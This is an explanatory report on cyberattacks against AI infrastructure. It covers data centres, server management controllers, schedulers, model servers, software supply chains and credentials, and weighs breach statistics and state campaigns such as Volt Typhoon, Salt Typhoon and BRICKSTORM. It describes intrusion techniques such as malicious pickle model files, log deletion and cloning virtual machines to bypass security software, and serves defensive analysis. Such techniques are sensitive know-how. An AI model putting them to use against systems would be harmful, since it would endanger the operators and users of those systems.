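# Cyberattacks on AI infrastructure and the shifting goals of attackers

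## Attackers' aims and the parts of AI infrastructure

AI infrastructure is the equipment and software that organisations use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for users. It ranges from a data centre's power supply to the programs that divide work among thousands of chips and the files that hold the finished models. Attackers break into it for much the same reasons as other computer systems: to copy data, extort money, keep access for later, run their own work on the machines, or do damage. Whether their interest has shifted from data and ransom towards control of the machines themselves is an open question, and answering it requires a careful definition of an aim.

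### Aim, way in and effect

Accounts of intrusions often do not distinguish between the attacker's aim, initial access and the effect. The aim is what the attacker wants. Initial access is how the attacker first gets into a system, for example with a stolen password or through a flaw in a program. The effect is what happens to the victim's machines and data. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* sorts effects by the property they harm: confidentiality (outsiders do not see the data), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) or availability (it is there when people need it).

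Publicly known software flaws have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public list. *CVE-2023-25505 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the management firmware of an NVIDIA AI server. An attacker who already has the right permissions can use the flaw to disrupt the machine, read information or run programs on it. The CVE number therefore identifies one step of an attack but not the attacker's aim.

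The same caution applies to catalogues of attackers' methods, because they don't show an attacker's overall aim. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a widely used catalogue that groups methods by the goal of each step. Persistence, for example, means keeping access through restarts and changed credentials, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Lateral movement means going from the first machine to others on the same network. Attackers take both steps in pursuit of some further aim. The last group, "impact", is closer to an aim but combines methods that serve different ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists encrypting data, wiping disks and hijacking computing power in this group, though the attackers may want to blackmail the victim, sabotage its systems or use its computing power.

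Which attacks appear in the statistics also depends on definitions. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), a yearly analysis of cases from many contributors, uses "breach" only for confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. It calls events that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability in other ways "incidents". An attack that takes over a thousand AI chips for a month without copying any data would therefore not appear in the breach figures.

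Data theft is the most familiar of the five aims. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) reports that one person broke into ten Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 and copied about 150 gigabytes of data. Extortion usually relies on ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Some gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Attackers who seek lasting access may gain nothing visible for years. For example, a foreign intelligence service might enter an electricity company's network, make no noticeable changes, and keep a hidden account so that it could cut the power in a later conflict. Analysts call this pre-positioning.

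Some attackers want to steal computing power. A criminal who finds a company's key to a paid AI model can send requests at the company's expense or sell that access to others. This is commonly called LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Attackers who want to cause damage may wipe disks or stop services, or they may tamper with a system less noticeably, such as by altering a fraud detector so that it lets certain payments through.

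The same foothold can serve all five aims. For example, a company that trains AI models to read X-rays might run a model server, a program that loads a trained model and answers requests to it over a network. An engineer leaves the server open to the internet without a password. An intruder uses a flaw in the program to run commands on the machine, finds a key stored there for the company's other servers, and moves on to them. Up to this point, the traces would be the same whether the intruder was a spy or a blackmailer.

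| Aim | What the intruder does next | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Copies the X-rays and the trained model | Loss of confidentiality; everything still works |
| Extortion | Encrypts the storage and demands payment | Loss of availability, and of confidentiality if the intruder copied the files first |
| Lasting access | Adds a hidden administrator account and goes quiet | A small loss of integrity that no user notices |
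| Use of computing power | Mines cryptocurrency on the AI chips at night | Slower training and a higher electricity bill |
| Damage | Deletes a half-finished training run or alters the model | Loss of availability or integrity |

An intruder can have more than one aim, or change aims during an attack. Someone who broke in to use the chips may later sell the access to a ransomware gang, and attackers can also encrypt data to hide an earlier theft. Investigators mostly have to infer the aim from the attack's effects and from what they know about the attacker. If they catch the intruder early, there may not be any effects yet.

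In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) wrote that attackers were moving from conventional goals, such as gaining higher permissions and moving through networks, to manipulating the outputs of AI systems. But higher permissions are a means to other goals, and an attacker who wants to manipulate a model will usually need them too. The paper draws on academic attacks, demonstrations, past exploits and Smith and Ingram's own experience, and does not compare what attackers did from year to year. It makes a good case that AI gives attackers new things to damage, but does not establish that they have lost interest in the old ones.

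### The layers of AI infrastructure

Definitions of AI infrastructure vary. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) includes cooling, grid connections and energy generation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and its cooling to a separate effort. The broader definition is more useful here because an attacker can stop a model by disrupting power or cooling, without attacking the computers that run it.

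**The building, power and cooling layer** suits attackers who want to cause damage or extort money, because they can use it to interrupt everything above it. It holds no models or customer data to copy. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that such interruptions can put vital national functions at risk, since US government and defence bodies are building AI into their work. They can also waste a lot of money, because the owner bears most of a site's costs whether or not the chips do any work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and Epoch AI's model of such a site implies a total cost of about $8.5 billion a year, or some $23 million a day.

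**Servers, chips and firmware.** The servers contain AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and anyone who controls a server can use its chips and read the data that passes through them. Customers of a cloud company may share a chip. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator does not clear the chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data.

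Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to switch the server on and off remotely, see its screen and replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the controller works independently of the operating system, often outside the reach of security monitoring, and some of its functions remain available when the server is off. Reinstalling the operating system does not clean the controller, so an intruder who controls it can keep access to the server. The intruder may also be able to reach other machines, since thousands of servers in a GPU cloud can share management networks, according to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026).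 Both publications recommend a separate management network that cannot be reached from the internet.

A **control plane** is software that manages other machines. In a training cluster, where many linked servers work as one system to train a model, it includes the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips. Guo and Tomlinson name two common choices: Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which manages containers, the sealed packages in which cloud companies run programs. Because a scheduler runs code on many machines, an intruder who can give it orders doesn't need to break into them one by one. Each job may also give the intruder access to the data and keys of the user it runs as.

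An intruder can also do damage easily from here. Guo and Tomlinson note that one server failure can halt a training run of several weeks, and that at this scale hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Operators regularly save the state of a run so that they can resume it, which limits the loss unless the intruder deletes the saved states too. Frequent breakdowns might also make sabotage hard to recognise.

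**Model servers and gateways.** Outsiders connect to an AI system through this layer. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, an attacker who finds a model server without a password can use its chips for free, copy or tamper with its models and, where the software lets users run code, take over the whole machine.

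A model gateway passes requests on to models. Some gateways route users' requests to servers inside a data centre. Others forward requests from a company's staff to several outside providers. These company gateways hold the keys to all of the company's accounts, so an intruder can read the requests and spend the company's money. An attacker may also get the keys from a configuration file. Yang and colleagues describe how a server can publish such a file by mistake, revealing both the keys and the addresses of a company's AI systems, which help the attacker plan the next move.

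Almost all AI systems are built partly from **outside packages, models and datasets**. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together make up a plausible AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies on other software, which have dependencies of their own. The full set comes to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something that victims trust and install. One altered package can get the attacker into many organisations at once, past their firewalls and with the permissions of whoever installed it.

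Models can carry an attack in the same way. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how tampered model files, packages and build systems can let attackers use a harmless model to run code or steal data. Smith and Ingram explain how this can happen with pickle, a Python format in which developers often save models. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out on loading, so a malicious author can add code that runs when the victim opens the model. Developers can block this by switching on a loading mode that refuses such instructions, though older files may still need the unsafe mode.

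**Keys and tokens.** Programs identify themselves to one another with secret strings of characters, and these credentials connect all the other layers. Cesarano and Monperrus single out the automated systems that build and release software. One such system may hold the credentials for package collections, model stores and live clusters. An intruder inside it can also add malicious code to a release, which will still carry a valid signature because the legitimate system signed it. A key is often more useful to an attacker than a software flaw because its use looks like normal activity and it keeps working after the victim fixes the original security hole, until someone revokes it.

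### What sets AI systems apart

AI chips are unusually valuable to a thief. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a rental price of $2.82 an hour in January 2026 for the H100, a common NVIDIA chip. At that rate, a stolen server with eight of them provides about $540 worth of computing a day. A single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips costs up to $8.8 million to buy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*.

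Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are another target. Whoever has the file can run the model, so a thief who copies it gets the result of an enormous investment. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose maker gives the weights away, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Transferring that much data takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second and about two weeks at ten megabits per second. Limiting outgoing traffic can therefore slow a theft, and Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits as an option for high-security sites.

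Tampering is harder to detect in a trained model than in ordinary software. An independent party can often rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and compare the two copies bit by bit. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this check fails for trained models because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. A matching checksum proves that nobody changed the model file after its publication, but it can't reveal tampering during training.

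Much of the software is also young, and its developers often assumed it would run on a private network. According to *InferD* (2026), the dashboard of Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many machines, has no login by design because Ray's makers expect operators to put a firewall around it. Operators who do not are exposed by default. Security tools usually check for known vulnerabilities by comparing a program's version number with the range listed in a CVE entry, but Yang and colleagues found that AI projects number their versions too irregularly for many tools to do this.

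Most of the rest of AI infrastructure is ordinary cloud computing. AI clusters use Linux, containers and passwords, and Yang and colleagues call the main risks "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Smith and Ingram likewise think a conventional break-in is often more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that fill the academic literature, provided the attacker can get into the system.

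### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these attacks comes from breach statistics, incident reports, forensic records, internet scans for exposed machines, and honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. Laboratory attacks show what is possible, and experts offer judgements where cases are few. Security companies produce much of this material, and their data comes mainly from their own customers or sensors. Even Verizon, with its many contributors, acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter its dataset than classified ones. This gap is serious when the attacker is a state that wants to stay hidden.

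## Breach statistics on whether attackers' aims have changed

Large datasets of cyberattacks show clear changes in how attackers get in and which machines they attack, but give much weaker evidence that attackers' aims have changed. Most recorded intruders are still after money, and some increases that look like a change of aim come from changes in how the compilers collect and label cases.

### The growth of System Intrusion

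Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. It groups breaches into patterns by how they unfolded. One pattern, System Intrusion, covers the more elaborate break-ins, where outsiders combine hacking with malicious software. Its share of all breaches grew from 36% in the 2024 edition to 53% in 2025 and 61% in 2026.

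System Intrusion describes a method, so the category can include both a gang that steals and encrypts a hospital's files and a spy who copies a ministry's emails. Most of these breaches are extortion. Ransomware appeared in 77% of System Intrusion breaches and in 48% of all breaches. Because System Intrusion accounts for 61% of all breaches, its ransomware cases make up about 47% of the total. Nearly every ransomware case therefore falls within the pattern, and System Intrusion without ransomware makes up only about 14% of all breaches.

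Hylender and colleagues classify 88% of System Intrusion breaches as financial and 12% as espionage. Verizon puts espionage's share at 21% in education and 15% in manufacturing, but only 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare. Financial motives are far more common in all four industries. Ransomware's share of all breaches is the closest these figures come to a yearly measure of attackers' aims. It rose from 44% to 48%, when it should have fallen if attackers were losing interest in extortion.

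Part of the growth in System Intrusion's share also comes from a fall in the share of Miscellaneous Errors, such as an employee sending a file to the wrong person, from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 8% in the 2026 edition. These errors involve no attacker, but when their share shrinks, the shares of the other patterns grow even if the attacks stay the same. The last column of this table leaves out these errors.

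| Edition | System Intrusion | Miscellaneous Errors | System Intrusion as a share of the other breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | 25% | 48% |
| 2025 | 53% | 12% | 60% |
| 2026 | 61% | 8% | 66% |

On this basis, System Intrusion rose by 18 percentage points instead of 25. The 2025 row is rougher than the others because the shares Verizon gives for that year add up to 107%.

The sample also changed, as Hylender and colleagues took on new contributors and expanded their bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and on publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. Most such cases probably belong to System Intrusion, so adding them raises its share whether or not attackers behave differently. For example, if 53 of 100 breaches were System Intrusion, matching its share in the 2025 edition, adding 21 more from bulk collection would raise the share to 74 of 121, or 61%. Verizon's latest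 sample is the largest in the series' 19 editions, and the published shares do not separate the new material from the old.

### Ways in

The evidence that attackers' methods have changed is better. Leaving aside employees' mistakes and misuse, attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with the abuse of passwords or other credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Some of that drop occurred because Hylender and colleagues added a category for pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to trick someone, often over the phone. Without the new category, the credential figure would have been 16%. Attackers also use stolen credentials later in a break-in, and credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches.

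Slow patching may have contributed to attackers' growing use of software flaws. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, down from 38%, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Attackers may therefore turn to software flaws simply because more of them are unpatched.

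*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of these intrusions, a figure similar to Verizon's, and flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year in a row. In Verizon's cases, which come from insurers and police forces as well as forensics firms, flaws have only now overtaken stolen credentials.

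Kutscher also reports that voice phishing, in which the attacker phones an employee or a help desk, rose to 11% of intrusions, while email phishing fell to 6%. Phishing stayed at 16% of breaches in Verizon's data. The two companies define these categories differently and see different victims, so neither company's figures can be used to correct the other's.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access on to others, such as ransomware gangs. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred software during the initial infection, so the second group can start work at once. Attackers got in using access from an earlier compromise in 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, twice the share in 2024.

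These hand-offs make attackers' aims harder to count. The first group wants access it can sell and the second wants a ransom, but an analyst who sees only the first few minutes might conclude that the intruder wanted control of the machine. A 22-second hand-off also suggests that the first group often has a buyer before the break-in, in which case the access is one stage of an extortion attack from the start.

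Attackers are also changing how they control machines once inside. In Verizon's System Intrusion cases, the use of legitimate remote-management software, which IT departments use to maintain employees' computers, grew by 240% in a year, while the use of malicious software for the same purpose fell by 27%. Companies often allow the legitimate programs through their defences, and attackers don't need to set up servers to run them. Most of these intruders go on to demand money after taking control of devices.

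In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) describes a "fundamental shift" and says that attackers increasingly exploit the identities, systems, relationships and services that organisations trust. The report covers July 2025 to June 2026, so it is more recent than Verizon's data. But exploiting trusted identities and services is again a way of getting in and moving around, and it can serve any aim.

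### Targets

Network equipment, such as routers and firewalls, accounted for 5% of the breaches in Verizon's latest edition where the type of target was known, roughly triple the 1.5% of a year earlier. The 2025 edition gave the earlier figure as 0.3%, but Hylender and colleagues explain that they have since moved some remote-access devices from the server category into the network category, and the 1.5% reflects that change. The share for laptops, phones and other user devices fell from 8% to about 5%.

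Many routers and firewalls can't run ordinary security software, which makes them attractive to spies who want to stay hidden. Spies typically go undetected for longer than most other intruders. According to Kutscher, the median dwell time, or how long an intruder is in a system before being detected, was 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases, up from 11. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. The overall median could have risen because intruders have become better at hiding, which Kutscher thinks likely, or because the year's cases included more spies.

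Some attackers want the device itself. Hylender and colleagues describe old mobile-network routers that mining, oil and utility companies installed to connect sensors at remote sites. Attackers take over these routers and send traffic through them to hide where their attacks on others come from. Verizon classifies this motive separately, as "secondary". Between June and October 2025, internet scans found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems with a management page open to anyone, though attackers may control only some of them. The practice is also hard to measure from breach statistics, because an attacker can use a router as a relay without taking any of its owner's data.

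These counts have no separate category for AI infrastructure. Verizon's main asset types are servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media, so a training cluster would count as servers. Kutscher reports that high-tech companies were the most frequent victims in Mandiant's cases, at 17%, ahead of financial companies at 14.6%, which had led in the two previous years. The high-tech group presumably includes AI companies, but also many others. Kutscher also mentions QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that looks for AI tools on an infected computer and uses them to search for configuration files, so that the attacker can find secrets to use in the next step of the attack.

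### Extortion with and without encryption

Some extortion gangs no longer encrypt their victims' files and only steal data. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, 2026) describes a recent move towards this kind of extortion, citing work by the security companies Symantec and Carbon Black. This move is evidence against the idea that attackers have lost interest in data. The gangs still want a ransom, but theft alone leaves the victim's systems running, so the victim loses confidentiality and not availability.

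Other gangs are moving in the opposite direction and trying to cause as much disruption as they can, for instance by destroying backups so that the victim cannot recover without paying. Hylender and colleagues connect this to falling payments. If fewer victims pay, a gang has a reason to do more damage in each attack. In 2025, 69% of the ransomware victims in their data did not pay, up from 65% in 2024. That share also rose among victims whose files the attackers had encrypted.

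The 2025 share in the payment figures is based on about 400 cases, so chance alone could move it by four or five points in either direction, and one year's rise of four points is weak evidence of a change. The median payment also fell, from $150,000 to $139,875. This decline is better supported because it began before 2025 and remained when Verizon added data from firms that negotiate ransoms or track criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

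Hylender and colleagues also compared the victims that gangs name in public with payments into the gangs' wallets. For the median gang, about 9% of the named victims had paid. The other figure implies 31%, but it uses a different denominator. Gangs invent victims or list old ones again to look more successful, and they sometimes leave out victims who pay quickly. Counts of ransomware attacks based on the gangs' websites contain both errors. Better data may come from Australia, where companies with a yearly turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report any ransom payment within 72 hours since May 2025.

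The share of incidents with an interruption of service rose significantly in Verizon's data, partly because its analysts changed how they record ransomware attacks. In earlier years they usually recorded that an attack had made data unreadable, but did not consistently record the downtime that followed. Now they record both. Hylender and colleagues say that large outages have also become more common in their data. They give the example of an attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025, which disrupted online sales, stock tracking and refrigerator monitoring for weeks and caused an estimated loss of £300 million.

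Even a well-known case can be hard to classify. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes an attack on the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace that disrupted at least seven major European airports in September 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed that it was ransomware. A gang called Everest said it had broken in nine days earlier and taken data on 1.5 million passengers, but denied using ransomware. Two separate groups may have been in the company's systems at the same time. An analyst could classify the case as one extortion attack with encryption, or as a data theft and an unrelated disruption, depending on which account they believe.

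### European counts with other leading motives

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026) ranks attackers' aims very differently. It classifies 57.3% of incidents in the EU in 2025 as ideological, 29.3% as financial and 5.9% as espionage. Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 51.3% of all incidents. Hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, carried out much of this activity. Another 39.5% of incidents involved unauthorised access.

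The difference lies mainly in what ENISA counts. A DDoS attack on a website rarely exposes data, so it usually isn't a breach by Verizon's definition, but ENISA counts it as an incident. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a total of 8,257 incidents, with DDoS making up 81.8% of those against public administration. ENISA gathered its material mostly from open sources, with some anonymised information from member states and partners. This probably favours publicly visible attacks, including those by hacktivists, who usually want their attacks to be seen.

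Of the incidents that were not ideological, about 69% were motivated by money and about 14% by espionage. That espionage share is close to Verizon's 12% for System Intrusion. This rough comparison suggests that the two datasets differ more in which incidents they include than in intruders' motives.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. ENISA considers that financially motivated attacks, especially ransomware, had the greatest short-term impact. According to Rottinger and colleagues, the pro-Russian NoName057(16), Europe's most active hacktivist group, rarely causes a long outage. One exception was a DDoS attack just before Christmas 2025 that repeatedly blocked the French postal service's websites, parcel tracking and online banking.

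A third European count, the *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, comes from CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Espionage and pre-positioning together make up 38% of recorded activity, and cybercrime makes up 30%. EU institutions hold diplomatic and political information, so it is not surprising that they attract more spies than the average company. Cybercrime's share grew from the year before, which does not fit a general shift away from financial motives. The report counts espionage and pre-positioning together, so its figure can't show whether spies are moving from one to the other.

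| Source | Cases counted | Financial or criminal | Espionage | Ideological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | System Intrusion breaches worldwide, November 2024 to October 2025 | 88% | 12% | Not listed |
| ENISA | Incidents in the EU, 2025 | 29.3% | 5.9% | 57.3% |
| CERT-EU | Activity against EU institutions and their surroundings, 2025 | 30% | 38%, including pre-positioning | Not listed |

ENISA's editions are also hard to compare over time. The previous one covered 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, as ENISA notes, and the new one covers 8,257 from the whole of 2025. The two share six months, so the increase is not year-on-year growth. In a further report, from November 2026, ENISA again names ideology as the main driver of incidents, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'ye yönelik siber tehdit seviyesi yüksek kalmaya devam ediyor*.

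### Databases that record effects over many years

Yearly industry reports are poorly suited to measuring slow change, but university researchers have built public databases that go back further and record what each attack did. The University of Maryland's database, which Harry and colleagues maintain, contains 16,382 events since 2014. Its staff collect news reports automatically and check each case by hand. They classify each attack's effect as disruptive, exploitive (the attacker took information), or mixed. They record the motive separately, so researchers can distinguish a criminal who stops a factory for ransom from an activist who stops it in protest.

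Harry and colleagues find that information theft is still the most common effect of attacks. Criminals were responsible for 74.5% of events from 2014 to 2025, and hacktivists came second with 13.2%. Mixed attacks, typically ransomware with data theft, peaked in 2022 and 2023. Purely disruptive attacks jumped in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CISSM, the Maryland research centre where the database began, reports that disruptive attacks returned to their usual level in 2023. The jump looks like a response to the war, and this record shows no lasting move towards disruption.

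The database also has a break in its series, in January 2025, when the researchers added a service that monitors news in more than 65 languages. The United States' share of events fell from 48.8% before the change to 36.9% afterwards, which Harry and colleagues attribute to better coverage of other countries. Wider coverage could also change the mix of motives and effects, since a local newspaper and a specialist security website probably don't report the same kinds of attack. The researchers mark the change in the data so that users can account for it.

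The entry rules are a bigger problem for the question of control. An event is included only if the researchers can identify a victim and observe an effect. Pre-positioning meets neither condition until someone discovers and reports it. The list of motives includes financial gain, espionage, sabotage and protest, but has no separate category for stolen computing power or access held in reserve. Attackers' growing interest in either could go almost unnoticed in the totals.

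The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a database used by Rottinger and colleagues, comes closer to recording attackers' aims. It covers politically relevant operations since 2000, which leaves out most ordinary crime. It has separate categories for data theft, disruption, and hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a system. It also separates hijackings where the attacker misused the system from those where nothing further happened. In 2025 it recorded 179 operations against EU targets, down from 211, and 41 ransomware attacks in EU member states.

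There is some evidence that Russian groups have changed their behaviour and are choosing disruption more often, but the figures do not show that attackers in general are doing so. Over 69% of the operations attributed to Russian actors included a disruptive element, compared with 55% a year earlier. One group took control of a Norwegian dam in April 2025 and released water for hours before anyone noticed. Such cases are rare, and much of the disruption comes from cheap DDoS attacks. The average intensity of operations in the EU fell from 2.8 to 2.6 on EuRepoC's scale, and the number at the two highest levels fell from 18 to 11.

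Rottinger and colleagues find that Chinese groups, by contrast, focus on espionage and on hijacking without misuse, which they think may be pre-positioning. They list only 34 operations attributed to Chinese actors in 2025, four of them against EU member states. The true scale is probably much larger, because public reports often describe one campaign that exploited the same flaw at many organisations without naming them, and EuRepoC can then record only a single operation.

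Breach databases may also record the wrong motive for some of these intrusions. In 2025 a ransomware group called Warlock and two Chinese state-linked groups exploited the same flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the flaws were public. Analysts suspect that Warlock is tied to state-linked groups. Rottinger and colleagues raise the possibility that such groups use ransomware to hide spying or to cover their exit. A database that classifies these attacks by their ransom notes would then list espionage as crime.

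## Incident reports on long-term access and attacks on core systems

For studying intruders who get in and wait, reports on individual campaigns are more useful than breach databases because investigators trace what the intruders did over months or years. However, these reports cover only the campaigns that somebody found, and governments with a stake in the matter wrote several of the most important reports.

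### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state, broke into US organisations that provide communications, energy, transport and water. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory by US agencies and partners in four other countries, interprets the campaign as pre-positioning. The US agencies had "high confidence" that the group was entering office networks so that it could later reach operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery such as pumps and turbines.

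The group usually got in through a router, a firewall or a VPN appliance, which lets staff connect to the company network from outside. It used publicly known flaws and sometimes flaws that nobody had reported yet. Next it looked for an administrator's password, which some victims had stored insecurely on the device. With that password it moved to the domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network, and copied the database of scrambled passwords. The group could then try to crack the passwords on its own computers, where the victim could not see the attempts.

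Once inside, the group rarely used malicious software. It mostly ran the administration tools that come with Windows, a practice security specialists call "living off the land". Antivirus programs look mainly for malicious files, so they had little to detect. The commands also resembled an administrator's ordinary work, and in some cases the intruders may have avoided using a stolen account outside its owner's working hours. They also deleted selected log entries, so CISA advises organisations to send their logs to a central store, where an intruder on one machine cannot easily erase them.

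The agencies inferred the group's aim from its behaviour. They found signs that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years, during which it did little except explore the network and update its stolen passwords. It probably copied the password database from three of one victim's domain controllers over four years, and it copied another victim's database twice in nine months. Security companies that investigated the group likewise saw it steal passwords and then become inactive without taking other data. Some victims were small organisations that provide critical services to larger ones or to important regions, and a small utility has few secrets worth years of effort.

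The intruders also tried to reach the control equipment, testing manufacturers' default passwords on it. In one confirmed case, they had moved to a control system and could have reached a second. The agencies concluded that neither the choice of targets nor the behaviour fitted traditional espionage.

The industrial-security company Dragos found that Volt Typhoon kept attacking US utilities through 2025, after the campaign had been publicly exposed, and that some of the break-ins may never be discovered, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. The Washington Times (2026) describes CI Fortify, a May 2026 US government initiative, as partly a response to the group.

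### Salt Typhoon

A second Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, used similar access for a different purpose. The intruders focused on telecommunications companies, particularly the large routers that carry traffic across a company's network and those that connect it to customers. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory led by the US National Security Agency, dates the activity to at least 2021. The agencies had seen the intruders exploit only publicly known flaws, which generally had fixes or workarounds.

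The intruders changed the routers' settings to keep their access. They added their own addresses to the lists of permitted connections and opened extra ports for remote logins. They also set up tunnels, which wrap one stream of data inside another so that the hidden stream blends in with normal traffic. In some cases they had a router send them a copy of the traffic passing through it. They could follow trusted links from one company's network into another's.

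The attackers in this case sought information. The NSA and its partners say the stolen data can help Chinese intelligence services identify and track people's communications and movements around the world. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon both kept access to network equipment for years, so one cannot infer an intruder's aim from persistence alone.

Some people also see Salt Typhoon as preparation for attack. Utility Dive quotes a speaker at a US hearing who said that both Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon were laying the ground for destructive attacks during a conflict over Taiwan. Anyone who can change a router's settings can usually also stop it working, so this kind of espionage gives spies the ability to disrupt networks whether or not they want it. The published evidence for Salt Typhoon is about data collection, while the evidence for Volt Typhoon includes attempts to reach machinery.

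### Why intruders stay on edge devices and hypervisors

Routers, firewalls and VPN appliances sit at the edge of a network, exposed to the internet, and handle much of the traffic in and out. They usually lack security software, and they have little storage, so they keep few traces for investigators. Kutscher reports that some spies use the devices' own traffic-recording functions to collect passwords and other data without accessing an employee's computer. Prompt patching only partly solves the problem because, in Mandiant's data, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the fix came out.

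Hypervisors have some of the same weaknesses. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Companies control many hypervisors at once through a control plane such as VMware's vCenter. AI companies rely on the same kinds of network equipment as other businesses, and many cloud providers use hypervisors to rent out servers with AI chips.

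Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden remote-access program, went undetected in this layer for 393 days on average. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes Mandiant's investigations of these break-ins at US law firms, software providers and technology companies. Yoder and colleagues attribute the program to a group of suspected Chinese hackers and closely related groups. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so an investigator called in to one of them on day 393 would have no logs from the first 303 days, including the day of the break-in. In many cases, Yoder and colleagues could not establish how the intruders had got in.

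The intruders also used vCenter to get around security software. In at least two cases they copied virtual machines that held passwords, such as domain controllers. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran, but they could still open the disks and take files. They usually deleted the copy soon afterwards. In one log, the sequence from copying a domain controller to deleting the copy took 28 minutes.

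Removing such an intruder is difficult. BRICKSTORM started again whenever an infected appliance restarted, and the group typically kept two or more other infected appliances in reserve. At one company, it installed a new copy after the investigation had begun, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months away. Yoder and colleagues recommend first listing every appliance, then looking for any that contact unfamiliar internet addresses or log in to Windows machines, which appliances seldom have reason to do.

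The group took data, including source code and the emails of developers, administrators and people whose work related to China's economic interests. But Yoder and colleagues think the break-ins may also have helped prepare for later ones. Stolen source code can help attackers find new flaws, and access to a software provider can give them a way into its customers' systems. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that dozens of organisations were affected.

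### Ransomware attacks on backups and hypervisors

Criminals now attack the same management layer, usually to make recovery harder. Kutscher describes a "systemic shift" in 2025 towards ransomware attacks on backups, virtualisation managers and identity services, which control who can log in to what. Some attackers exploited badly configured certificate services, which issue digital proofs of identity, to create administrator accounts that kept working after the victim changed its passwords. They also deleted backups from cloud storage.

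A gang that encrypts the storage beneath a hypervisor can disable all of its virtual machines at once, without breaking into each one or defeating the security software inside. If the backups are gone as well, the victim must pay or rebuild its systems. A gang could put the operator of a training cluster in the same position if it managed to take over the cluster's scheduler and delete the saved states of its training runs.

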